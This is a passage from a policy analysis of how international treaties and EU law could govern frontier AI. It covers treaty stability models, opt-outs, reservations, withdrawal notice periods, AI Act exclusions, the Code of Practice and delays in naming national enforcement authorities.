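The nine carry on because stopping would hurt them too. They could threaten to abandon the treaty if any country left, but once one had left, each of the nine would get 5.5 by continuing and nothing by carrying out the threat. Barrett assumes that governments can always renegotiate, so nobody believes the threat.

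Barrett also found that treaties achieve least when countries have the most to gain from cooperating. If compliance cost 9.5 instead of 3.5, a treaty among all ten countries would give each a gain of only 0.5, but it would be stable because they would gain nothing if even one left.

This also shows why a membership list can be misleading. If the treaty let any country sign and then opt out of the expensive duty, all ten might sign, but only four would comply with it, and the result would be the same as before.

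Other models give even more pessimistic results. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) explains a standard result in which at most three countries cooperate, however many there are. In that model, each member does more as the group grows, and its costs rise with the square of its effort. A country that leaves a large group therefore saves a great deal, while each remaining member cuts back only slightly in response. Harstad points out that real agreements are often much larger. Larger groups can be stable in a richer version of the model that includes investment in technology and lets members choose how long the treaty lasts.

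Frontier AI also differs from Barrett's example in that countries are far from identical. Most have no frontier developer, so they give up little by complying and achieve little. The right four members could cover nearly all the risk, but if one country with several developers refused, the others could lose far more than the example suggests.

### When an opt-out is worth offering

A limited opt-out can bring in a country that would otherwise refuse to join. In the five-developer example, suppose one government accepts everything except outside audits, and its developer's risk falls to 1% instead of 0.5%. The total risk is then 3.0%, compared with 3.9% if that government stays out and 2.5% if it joins fully. With these numbers, offering the opt-out lowers expected risk only if there is less than a two-thirds chance that the government would have joined on full terms without the opt-out.

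A government that intends to join anyway has a strong incentive to say it won't, in order to get an exemption. Other governments may also ask for the same exemption once they see one granted. If all five developers were at 1%, the total would be 4.9%, which is worse than losing one country completely.

Excusing the most reluctant government, or leaving it out, may let the others agree on stricter rules. Whether this lowers the total risk depends on how many developers the rules still cover. Strict rules covering three of the five developers leave a total risk of 5.4%, slightly more than moderate rules that hold each of the five to 1%. Strict rules covering four developers leave 3.9%, which is lower than either.

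An opt-out can also insure against a bad common rule. If regulators required a safeguard that turned out to have a serious flaw, a jurisdiction that had chosen a different approach would provide a comparison and an alternative. But the direct protection is small. Suppose a bad rule raised each covered developer's risk to 3%. Exempting one developer would lower the total risk only if the rule had more than about a 60% chance of being bad, and nobody should adopt a rule that likely to be bad.

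The insurance argument must therefore depend mostly on learning. Catastrophes are too rare to show quickly whether the true figure is 0.5% or 2%, so regulators would have to compare near misses and test results. An exempt country that shares neither provides very little insurance.

Revising the common rule often protects against error with less loss than allowing opt-outs. In one of Harstad's examples, countries fix their emission limits before they know how serious the problem will be, and the expected loss rises with the square of the typical error. A treaty can reduce that loss by scheduling a renegotiation. Harstad finds that it is better to keep the old limits in force during the talks than to let them expire, because countries then have to prepare for the limits possibly continuing. For frontier AI, this would mean reviewing a safety duty every two years, say, while requiring developers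 to follow it until governments agree on a replacement.

### Do stricter treaties lose members?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, give the main argument for a trade-off between a treaty's depth and its membership. They define depth as how far a treaty makes governments depart from what they would have done anyway. Other scholars had noticed that governments mostly keep their treaties without much enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that this may only show that governments choose treaties that require little change.

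Downs and colleagues model two countries cutting tariffs from 100%. The deeper the cut, the more each side can gain by cheating, so the longer the other side has to threaten to retaliate. In their example, the threat of retaliation for two periods is enough to support a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37%. One way to make a deeper agreement is therefore to admit only countries that will rarely be tempted to cheat. But Downs and colleagues say they do not know whether the trade-off between depth and membership is real.

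Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that the trade-off depends on assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. If eleven countries vote on a single pollution limit, they get the limit that the middle country wants. Leaving out the six most reluctant countries moves the middle and produces a stricter limit. But many treaties don't require a single policy. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases both left members with different levels of pollution.

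In Gilligan's model, when members can have different limits, including a reluctant country can make the others do more. In one example, without a treaty, four countries would each emit 1 unit of pollution and a fifth would emit 2.

| | Emissions of the four | Emissions of the fifth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Treaty among the four | 1.47 | 2.00 | 3.47 |
| Treaty among all five | 0.84 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

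The fifth country cuts its pollution by only a third, but the cut still benefits the other four, so whoever proposes the treaty can ask more of them before they would prefer to reject it.

Gilligan acknowledges a major limitation, which is that the model assumes there is no treaty in a given round if any invited country refuses. Negotiations then continue, so no country can refuse and still benefit from what the others do. Without that assumption, the fifth country would rather stay out, because it does better when the other four make a treaty without it. Gilligan's result is therefore good evidence that a treaty should let duties vary, but weak evidence that a reluctant government will sign.

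A partial opt-out is one way to let duties vary, and it should work best where risks add up, because even a smaller improvement by one developer lowers the total risk. It works much less well for a weakest-link duty, such as protecting copies of the same model from theft. Thieves need to steal only the worst-protected copy, so letting one country adopt half the security may be nearly as bad as letting it adopt none.

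The evidence from treaties is mixed. In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) examined several features of treaty depth separately. They found that more specific obligations went with lower participation, but monitoring and enforcement did not. Treaties that offered assistance or ways to settle disputes attracted more countries. Spilker and Koubi, using data on 162 countries and 220 environmental agreements from 1950 to 2000, found that "hard" treaties deter countries from ratifying, and that countries were less likely to ratify when their legislature had to approve the treaty by a supermajority.

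That second finding is bad news for a frontier AI treaty that includes the United States. A formal treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators present, so if all 100 voted, it would need 11 Republicans even with the support of all 56 Democrats in the new Senate.

These studies can't show what would happen if diplomats added inspections to a particular AI treaty. Diplomats usually soften a text when they expect countries to refuse it, so the treaties with strict monitoring may be the ones whose members had little to hide. Ratification is also a poor measure of success, since a country can ratify a treaty and then do very little to carry it out. Still, the results suggest that negotiators should be more reluctant to trade away monitoring than the usual account of treaty depth implies, and should consider offering help, such as access to testing expertise, before offering exemptions.

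The stage of negotiation may matter as well. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that a large group's more varied preferences discourage depth in its first trade agreement, but that follow-up agreements should not have this problem. If the same is true of AI, a small group of governments might do better to write the first treaty and let others join later.

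### Waiting for enough members

Many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries have ratified them. If the minimum in Barrett's example were ten, any of the ten could stop the treaty by refusing to ratify. Each would choose between 6.5 and nothing, so all ten should join.

Again, nobody would believe the threat, because if one country refused, the other nine could lower the minimum and gain 5.5 each, while the country that refused would gain 9. Four is the only minimum that countries would not renegotiate. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than their minimum, which suggests that the clause usually does more to help willing governments act together than to force unwilling ones to join. That is still useful for a government that would regulate its own developers if it knew its rivals would too.

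For frontier AI, minimum participation should be set as a share of developers or of computing power rather than a number of countries, because forty ratifications from countries with no frontier developer would barely reduce the risk. The Montreal Protocol used a similar test, based on consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. Gilligan reports that it came into force in 1989 with only 29 countries and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs).

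A high minimum also delays the treaty. Suppose four of the five developers' governments are ready and the treaty waits a year for the fifth. Waiting raises the risk that year from 3.9% to 9.6%, an increase of 5.7 percentage points. Including the fifth developer then lowers the risk by about 1.5 points a year, so it would take almost four years to make up for the delay. The four should start without the fifth government unless the wait is likely to be short, or unless starting would remove its reason to join.

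### Trade restrictions

Almost every country belongs to the Montreal Protocol, and Barrett credits its restrictions on trade with non-members for deterring free riders. In the ten-country example without trade restrictions, a country always does 2.5 better outside the treaty than inside it. If each member's restrictions lower an outsider's payoff by 0.5, four members lower it by 2, which isn't enough to make joining worthwhile, but six lower it by 3, which is. The hard part is getting from four members to six, after which every remaining country prefers to join without further persuasion.

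Barrett also explains why the ozone problem was unusually easy to solve. The benefits of banning the chemicals so far exceeded the costs that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country had one. The treaty mainly had to make a ban attractive to poorer countries, partly through payments, and stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

Governments don't agree on frontier AI the way they did on ozone, since the United States hosts several of the leading developers and Congress has not yet passed even a reporting law. Frontier AI rules would therefore have to rely much more on trade restrictions than the ozone rules did. Such restrictions, including the import ban that Trager and colleagues proposed, would also be harder to apply, because customs officers can't inspect software the way they can inspect tanks of CFCs.

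### A club that charges outsiders

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed a simpler penalty. Members of a club would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put the same small tariff on all imports from non-members, whether or not making them caused much pollution. The tariff is meant to make countries join, so it doesn't need to match the harm done by each product.

In Barrett's basic model, members can punish a country only by polluting more, which also harms the members themselves. But in the trade models that Nordhaus uses, a country gains slightly by putting a small tariff on others, so members have a reason to carry out a threat to impose one.

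Nordhaus tested the idea in a simulation of 15 regions, with four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10%. Each region joined only if it gained by joining. In one example, the United States decides whether to join the other high-income countries at a carbon price of $25 a ton. Compared with staying out, joining would cost it $8.2 billion a year without a tariff, but would leave it $44.1 billion a year better off with a 4% tariff.

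No region joined without a tariff in any of the simulations. When Nordhaus started with the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol and gave them no way to penalize outsiders, the group always collapsed. A 3% tariff was enough to achieve all the potential gains from cooperation at a carbon price of $25, and a 5% tariff achieved nearly all of them at $50.

The club failed when the target carbon price was $100. Even a 10% tariff didn't bring every region in, and with medium tariffs the global average carbon price was lower than with the $50 target. The cost of joining rises steeply as the rules get stricter, but the cost of the tariff to an outsider does not. Many regions therefore preferred to pay the tariff, and as the club shrank, staying out cost less.

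A tariff of a few percent on all of a country's exports would far exceed what its developers would spend on publishing frameworks, reporting incidents and paying for audits, so a club of countries that imposed one on outsiders might well spread those duties. The tariff would probably not persuade a government to hold back a model that it considered essential to its military or economic lead. Rules requiring that would need a much larger penalty or a government that already wanted them.

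Nordhaus acknowledges that his simulation assumes governments change trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation, and he warns that the proposal could damage the open trading system. He also notes that the simulation leaves out catastrophic thresholds, where a little more pollution suddenly does enormous harm, which could make a club's membership unstable. Some frontier AI risks may have similar thresholds.

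The assumption about retaliation is the least realistic one for AI. The most important outsider could be the United States, which could respond by restricting access to advanced chips or American models, as it briefly did with Anthropic's in June 2026. If the United States belonged to the club, it could penalize outsiders by restricting their access to chips. But chip restrictions lack the tariff's main advantage, because an exporter that loses sales has a reason to make exceptions.

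## Writing opt-outs, reservations and exit clauses

A government that won't accept a frontier AI rule in full may still accept most of it. How much the other governments lose depends largely on how the drafters word the exception, starting with who holds it, what it removes, and whether it lets the holder apply weaker or stricter rules than everyone else.

| Who holds it | What it removes | Direction | Real clause |
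|---|---|---|---|
| Country | An actor: private companies | Weaker | Council of Europe AI convention, Article 3(1)(b): each country chooses how to cover companies |
| Country | An activity: national security work | Weaker | The same convention, Article 3(2) |
| State in a federation | A duty to legislate | Weaker | The same convention, Article 33: the federal government only has to encourage its states to act |
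| Company | A standard way of proving compliance | Weaker | EU Code of Practice: a company can sign one chapter and not the others |
| Company | A start date | Weaker | EU AI Act: models sold before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 |
| State in a federation | A federal ceiling | Stricter | Clean Air Act: California's waiver for vehicle emissions |

A country's opt-out can free every developer on its territory at once, whereas a company's opt-out leaves its local rivals bound and gives them a reason to complain. Legislatures can extend start-date exemptions by moving the date, although these exemptions look the mildest because they end automatically. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, 16 months after the original deadline.

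Exceptions that let a government be stricter are less common. France, for example, could not easily add a yearly outside audit for frontier developers. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the EU's treaty, which lets a country introduce stricter rules later only with the Commission's approval. The country must show new scientific evidence about the environment or working conditions, and a problem specific to its territory. Catastrophic risk from AI fits neither condition well.

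### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 countries, separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. The treaty protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has no specific duties for frontier models, but negotiators of a frontier treaty would probably face demands for the same exceptions as in this one.

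The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024) requires every party to apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other private activity, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, but it can choose between applying the treaty's main chapters to companies and taking "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice when it signs or ratifies and may amend the declaration at any time, so a government that starts with full coverage can later switch to looser measures.

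The treaty doesn't define an appropriate measure, and it creates no court. Parties settle disputes by negotiation and, within two years of joining, report on what they have done. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the treaty did not cover public and private actors equally, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* links this difference to the treaty's negotiation within the Council of Europe, whose human rights treaties mainly bind governments.

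The treaty does not cover national defense at all. A party also does not have to apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", but those activities must still respect international law and the country's democratic institutions. "Related to" is loose wording. In its June 2026 order, for example, the US treated even Anthropic's general-use model Fable as a national security matter. The treaty also excludes research on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

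Article 34 permits only one reservation, for federal countries. A federal government can accept the treaty for itself and, where its states have the power to legislate, merely recommend the treaty to them. Countries can still use the declaration on private companies to achieve much of what other reservations would have allowed.

The treaty is not yet in force. The entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Overheid.nl), listed 21 signatories as of October 23, 2026: the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States, Uruguay and 15 Council of Europe members outside the EU. Only the EU had ratified, doing so on May 15, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

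Five signatories must ratify the treaty, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU counts toward the five but not the three. No EU country has signed separately, so those three ratifications will probably have to come from the other 15 members. If the four missing ratifications were all completed in December 2026, the treaty would take effect on April 1, 2027.

Three signatories have declared how they will cover companies. Norway will apply the treaty's main chapters to them. The EU will do the same through its AI Act, so the treaty adds little to companies' existing obligations there. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying any. The United States has not declared a choice and could wait until it ratifies.

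If it did ratify, a San Francisco developer's position would depend on its customer:

| What the developer does | What the US government would owe | New duty for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a chatbot to the public | Address the risks by a method it chooses | None until a US lawmaker or regulator acts |
| Runs software that decides benefit claims for a federal agency | Apply the treaty | Probably, through agency rules or the contract |
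| Runs the same software for a California agency | Encourage California to act, if the US makes the federal reservation | None until California acts |
| Trains and tests an unreleased model | Usually nothing | None |
| Supplies an intelligence agency | Nothing under this treaty for national security work | None |

Ratification alone would therefore add no duty for a developer that sells only to private customers. The US government could point to existing consumer protection law and its voluntary testing agreements as its appropriate measures. Other parties might call that inadequate, but they could not fine anyone. Even if the United States chose to apply the main chapters to companies, domestic law would still have to impose the duties, because those chapters require governments to "adopt or maintain" measures.

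The federal reservation would be a weaker excuse for not regulating developers, since Congress can do so directly. The reservation would matter more for California's police and welfare agencies.

### What the AI Act leaves out

The EU drew its own security exclusion more narrowly. Article 2(3) of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI systems that public or private organizations sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The firm's *Recital 24* gives the Act's reasons, including that the EU treaty leaves national security to each country. For military uses, the recital adds that public international law is the more appropriate framework.

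The AI Act's military exclusion applies only to systems used "exclusively" for military purposes, so a model sold to both a defense ministry and hospitals stays under the Act. The Council of Europe convention, by contrast, would not cover the ministry's use. A separate version trained for the ministry alone would probably fall outside the Act. A regulator could still argue that the Act applies, because the military exclusion mentions only AI systems, while the research exclusion mentions both systems and models.

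Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* notes that national security, which the Act excludes, is hard to separate in practice from public security, which it covers. A counterterrorism tool shared by police and intelligence officers could fall into either category. The analysis adds that EU data protection law still applies to many excluded systems, and it identifies only two kinds that law doesn't cover: systems that process no personal data, and systems that process only the data of people outside the EU. This offers little protection against frontier risks, since data protection law doesn't address whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

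EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, summarizes the main research exclusion as covering systems developed for the sole purpose of scientific research, so a company that plans to sell its model can't rely on it. But a second exclusion covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, whatever the developer's purpose, except for testing in real-world conditions. This second exclusion makes the gap for internal models, described earlier, harder to close by interpretation.

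### Opting out one chapter at a time

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies an unusually well-designed choice. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and a company that follows them can use the code to show that it complies with the AI Act.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta was not listed, nor were large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews in August 2025 that about 26 companies had signed. Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft appear on both lists, so the shorter list does not mean that the biggest companies have left.

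Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, according to a Euronews report by Kroet (2025). The European Commission maintains that the code adds no obligations.

Refusing to sign the code leaves every duty in the Act in place. Meta must still document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and its most advanced models remain under the Act's heavier duties. Meta gives up only the standard way of proving compliance. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that non-signatories must report their measures to the AI Office and explain why these are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the code. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A company that signs only part of the code loses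 the benefits only for the chapters it skips, so xAI has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

That arrangement puts much of the burden of an opt-out on the company that wants it, and makes the code harder to avoid than its voluntary status suggests. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests in late August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies, infers from these requests that the office expects companies to sign the code or comply with its three chapters another way. If regulators use the code as the benchmark for everyone, Kaplan's objection becomes more serious, because a measure that went beyond the Act would then affect companies that had declined it. A non-signatory could still argue in court that the Act requires less.

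Older models have a separate exemption, whether or not the developer signed. Meta does not have to bring Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, into compliance until August 2, 2027. Three years is a long time for a frontier model, though few people may still be using it by then.

### Reservations and withdrawal under treaty law

A new treaty can set its own rules on reservations and exit. Where it doesn't, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) supplies them. The United States never ratified that convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

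A country can make a reservation when it signs or joins a treaty, unless the treaty forbids reservations or permits only other ones, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's purpose. Other parties can object, and a party that doesn't object within twelve months has usually accepted the reservation. An objection rarely keeps the reserving country out of the treaty. The treaty normally still applies between the two countries, except for the part the reservation covers.

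A reservation also frees other members from the same duty toward the country that made it. If Japan excluded itself from a duty to send other members incident reports, Canada would owe Japan no reports either. In a trade treaty, this reciprocity discourages reservations because each side wants the other's concessions. It discourages them much less in a safety treaty, where a country that matched another's exemption would also harm itself. A frontier AI treaty should therefore list the reservations it allows rather than rely on members' objections.

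*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) sets out the default rules for leaving a treaty. A party can withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no provision on withdrawal, there is no right to leave unless the parties intended one or the nature of the treaty implies it. A party that leaves on either of these grounds must give twelve months' notice under the Vienna Convention. It remains responsible for any breaches it committed before leaving.

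A country can also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances to leave a treaty, but only if the change undermines an essential basis of the country's consent and radically transforms its remaining obligations. Finke suggests that this might happen if a country outside an AI treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. However, the rule covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and anyone negotiating a frontier AI treaty would foresee this one. If governments want such a change to justify leaving, they need to write it into the treaty.

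### How long the notice should be

Finke's paper, presented at a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, surveys how earlier treaties on weapons and the environment end. None of them lists conditions under which the whole treaty lapses because it has done its job. They mainly regulate what happens when one country wants to leave early:

- The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" behind the decision.
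- The 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms required six months.
- The Paris Agreement on climate change requires a year, and nobody could give notice in its first three years.
- The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended for everyone at the end of 1936.

An extraordinary-events clause requires a country to give reasons for withdrawing, but the country usually judges those reasons itself. President George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing the need for defenses against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles. Finke rates this kind of clause high on preserving sovereignty but low on verifiability and on tracking the real level of risk.

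Finke assumes an agreement among the NATO countries and China that limits the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Some countries stay outside, with less capacity but enough to matter. Finke recommends that the agreement last five years, during which a new organization proposes conditions for raising the limit. If members can't agree on the conditions, they can extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member can leave earlier on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

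The four-month notice period is based on construction times. Finke imagines that an outsider gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data center. In Epoch AI's data, the fastest completed frontier data center took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site would take 12. A member that gave notice on the day construction began would be free to train a larger model by the time the outsider was ready. Four months is fairly short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau examined in 2010.

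This calculation protects a member from an outsider, but not the remaining members from a country that leaves. Suppose the departing country already has a suitable data center, while the others start building one on the day it gives notice and need 12 months to finish.

| Notice period | Outsider builds in 4 months | Departing member has a data center ready |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Member is free 1 month before the outsider is ready | Others are 9 months behind |
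| 4 months | Both are ready together | Others are 8 months behind |
| 12 months | Outsider is 8 months ahead | Nobody is ahead |

No single notice period works in both columns, so a treaty could set 12 months as the norm and shorten it to four if an inspection body confirmed that an outsider was building frontier AI. The inspectors would need some way to observe data centers in non-member countries, perhaps through satellite images and chip sales. Finke would drop the right to withdraw entirely if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

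The construction argument also applies only to limits on training. A country that leaves a treaty on incident reporting has nothing to build, and its developers could stop reporting as soon as the notice period ends. The notice period in such a treaty should last as long as the other governments need to replace the information, for example by requiring reports from any developer that sells to their residents.

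### How North Korea used up its notice

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. (Finke incorrectly gives the period as six months.) North Korea gave notice on March 12, 1993, after international inspectors asked to see two sites they suspected of holding nuclear waste. The United States used the notice period to open talks, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal on June 11, one day before it would have taken effect.

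In January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. Many governments rejected that argument, and Finke reports that the United Nations does not recognize the withdrawal. These objections did not bring the inspectors back, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

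Diplomats had 91 days after the first notice and one day after the second. An AI agreement with a four-month notice period and the same loophole would let a government announce its exit, suspend the notice on the last day, and then leave overnight at any time in the next decade. One sentence can close the loophole by stating that suspending a notice cancels it and that any new notice restarts the full period.

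But a longer notice period in 2003 might not have changed much. Nearly four years passed between the announcement and the test, enough time for the other members to respond if they had agreed on how. A frontier treaty should therefore specify what happens on the first day of any notice period, such as an inspection of large data centers and a halt to new chip deliveries. It should also keep its safeguards on any chips a departing country stockpiled as a member.

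### Three countries' exemptions inside the EU

Governments often refuse exemptions because they fear that everyone will want one. The EU has had formal exemptions for more than 30 years, and they have spread very little.

Denmark obtained four opt-outs in December 1992, after its voters narrowly rejected the Maastricht Treaty. They covered the single currency, defense, justice policy and EU citizenship. The citizenship opt-out soon became redundant because a later treaty gave every country the same assurance. Danes voted to keep the currency opt-out in 2000 and the justice opt-out in 2015. In June 2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, two-thirds voted to end the defense opt-out.

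Britain negotiated exemptions from the single currency and from a set of employment rules at Maastricht. A new Labour government gave up the employment exemption in 1997. That year, Britain and Ireland secured the right to stay out of the border-free Schengen area and to choose which justice measures to join. In 2014 Britain used a further right to drop about 130 older police and justice measures, and rejoined 35 of them the same day. Its remaining exemptions lasted until it left the EU in 2020. Ireland has kept its exemptions but often opts in, and it connected to the Schengen police database in 2021.

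Two of these exemptions appear in the AI Act. Ireland and Denmark are not bound by some of its limits on police use of AI, such as those on sorting people by biometric data. Neither exemption affects the duties of frontier developers.

The countries that joined the EU in 2004 and later got no permanent exemption from the euro. They had little bargaining power because they needed the approval of every existing member, whereas Britain and Denmark could block a treaty that the others wanted. So exemptions went mostly to governments with a veto. This pattern is less reassuring for frontier AI, because the United States has more leverage than Denmark ever had and has already won an exemption from the global minimum tax.

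Refusing a country an exemption did not always make it comply, either. Sweden has no right to stay out of the euro, but its voters rejected the currency in 2003, and it has avoided adopting it by never entering the exchange-rate system that countries must join first. An open exemption would at least have made Sweden's position clear to the other members.

None of the Danish, British or Irish exemptions had an expiry date, and most lasted for decades. Those that ended did so after an election, a war or a departure from the EU, not through a scheduled review. Denmark still has the exemption it voted on in 2015, but losing benefits had some effect. After the vote, it had to give up full membership of Europol, the EU's police agency, and negotiated a lesser arrangement that required it to stay in Schengen and accept the EU court's jurisdiction.

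### A drafting test

Five questions separate an exception that a common rule can bear from one that hollows it out.

| Question | Convention: national security | AI Act: military and security | Code: one chapter only | AI Act: older models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the scope narrow? | No, "related to" is broad | Fairly, because of "exclusively" | Yes | Yes, older models only |
| Must the user give reasons? | No | No, the preamble gives general ones | No, but it must explain its alternative | No |
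| Does it expire? | No | No | No | Yes, in August 2027 |
| Do equivalent safeguards apply? | International law, with no special inspector | Some other EU law | Yes, the Act's duties remain | Not until the deadline |
| Does the user lose a matching benefit? | No | No | Yes | No |

The two security exceptions do worst, although they cover some of the most dangerous uses. Governments will not give them up, so a drafter has to make them narrower. One way is to exempt a named model or contract, never a whole company, and only for work with no civilian customer. The exemption ends if the developer later sells the model commercially.

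Publishing the reasons for an exemption could reveal military plans. The government could instead give them confidentially to a small panel of cleared officials from other members, and publish only the number of exemptions in force and the total computing power they cover. Rival governments may refuse to share even that much. A government that won't share its reasons with other members should at least have to show them to a domestic court or legislative committee that is independent of the agency using the model.

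Twelve months is a sensible limit for each exemption, with renewal only if the government gives a new statement of reasons. Because exemptions expire by default, the government that wants one has to make the case for keeping it, whereas Denmark's partners had to wait for a referendum to end an opt-out.

**Equivalent safeguards.** A military exemption should remove the duties to publish and to allow outside access, but keep the duties to protect the weights, test for dangerous capabilities and report any theft to someone in government. A separate agency should check compliance. This preserves most of the protection for everyone else with little loss of military secrecy.

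The last question needs more care than the others because some benefits also protect the countries that provide them. If a country opts out of incident reporting, the other members could stop recognizing its safety certificates and deny it a vote on the reporting rules. But they should keep warning it about stolen weights and newly discovered flaws, since an accident at one of its developers could harm them too.

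## Checking whether adopted rules are carried out

A government can avoid a common rule by only partly implementing it, without using any exception. Other governments may take a while to notice, because its law looks the same on paper as everyone else's. An outside observer can check five stages, each with its own sign of failure.

| Stage | What should happen | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | The duty applies on the date in the law | The legislature moves the date shortly before it arrives |
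| Named authority | A specific body has the legal power to enforce | After the deadline, the appointment is missing or still a draft |
| Staff and money | The body can examine the companies it supervises | It has very few technical staff per company |
| Inspection | Officials test companies' claims against their own evidence | Officials only collect documents that the companies wrote |
| Penalties | A breach has consequences | Known breaches lead to no order, fine or published explanation |

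Penalties are the hardest stage to judge. A regulator may never have fined anyone because companies are complying or because it hasn't inspected them, so the number of fines means little without the number of inspections.

### The EU's missing national authorities

The AI Act required every EU country to name two kinds of authority by August 2, 2025. A market surveillance authority checks AI products on sale, and a notifying authority approves the organizations that certify them. A week before the deadline, most countries were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. A month after the deadline, ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025) found seven of the 27 countries on the European Commission's official list.

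Progress since then has been slow. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) counted eight official contact points in March 2026. In June the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, found that nine countries had named both authorities, 12 had partly done so and six had named neither. In the latest count, from November 9, *Ευρώπη: Αδυναμία συνεννόησης για την ΑΙ* (Oikonomikos Tachydromos, 2026), citing Politico, reports that six countries had chosen no authority and ten had made only a provisional choice. That means 11 had finished by then, 15 months after the deadline.

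These counts don't measure quite the same thing. Spain created a new AI agency and was on the first official list, but the Future of Life Institute counts it as partly done because its notifying authority exists only in a draft law. Hungary appears in June as finished but in November as one of the six with no authority.

The delay matters less for frontier developers than for products built on their models, because the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models centrally. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps began to apply on December 2, 2026, and national authorities share its enforcement with the AI Office, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). People can also go to court themselves, but in a country that has no authority they cannot complain to a national regulator.

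Estonia shows how a delay in setting up AI supervision can become government policy. ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* reports that Liisa Pakosta, the responsible minister, expects decisions in 2027, early in the next parliament's term. She would also prefer that the EU do the supervising. This may be reasonable for a small country with few AI specialists, but the law binding Estonia does not leave supervision to the EU.

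The Commission can take a government to court, starting with a formal letter that allows two months for a reply. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, has asked it to do so over the AI Act. A similar failure under the EU's deforestation law suggests the process could be slow. That law required authorities to be in place by December 30, 2023, and EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) reports that the Commission had only just sent letters about them to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland. At the same pace, letters about AI authorities would go out in the summer of 2028. The comparison is a little unfair, since the EU had twice postponed the deforestation law's main duties and there was less urgency.

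A fine would take longer still, because the Commission would have to win one case and then, if the country didn't comply with the judgment, win another. The EU's Court of Justice can fine a country in the first judgment for failing to report how it has written an EU directive into national law, but that doesn't cover the AI Act, which needs no national legislation.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

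Parts of the AI Act failed at the first stage. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed many of the duties for high-risk AI systems six days before they would have started. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates for those duties. The amendment also changed two smaller deadlines.

| Duty | Old date | New date | Does it concern frontier models? |
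|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | Only if a developer sells such a system or supplies a company that does |
| High-risk systems built into products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | Same as above |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 | Yes, for chatbots and image generators, but not as a safety duty |
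| National test programs for new AI systems ("sandboxes") | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 | No |

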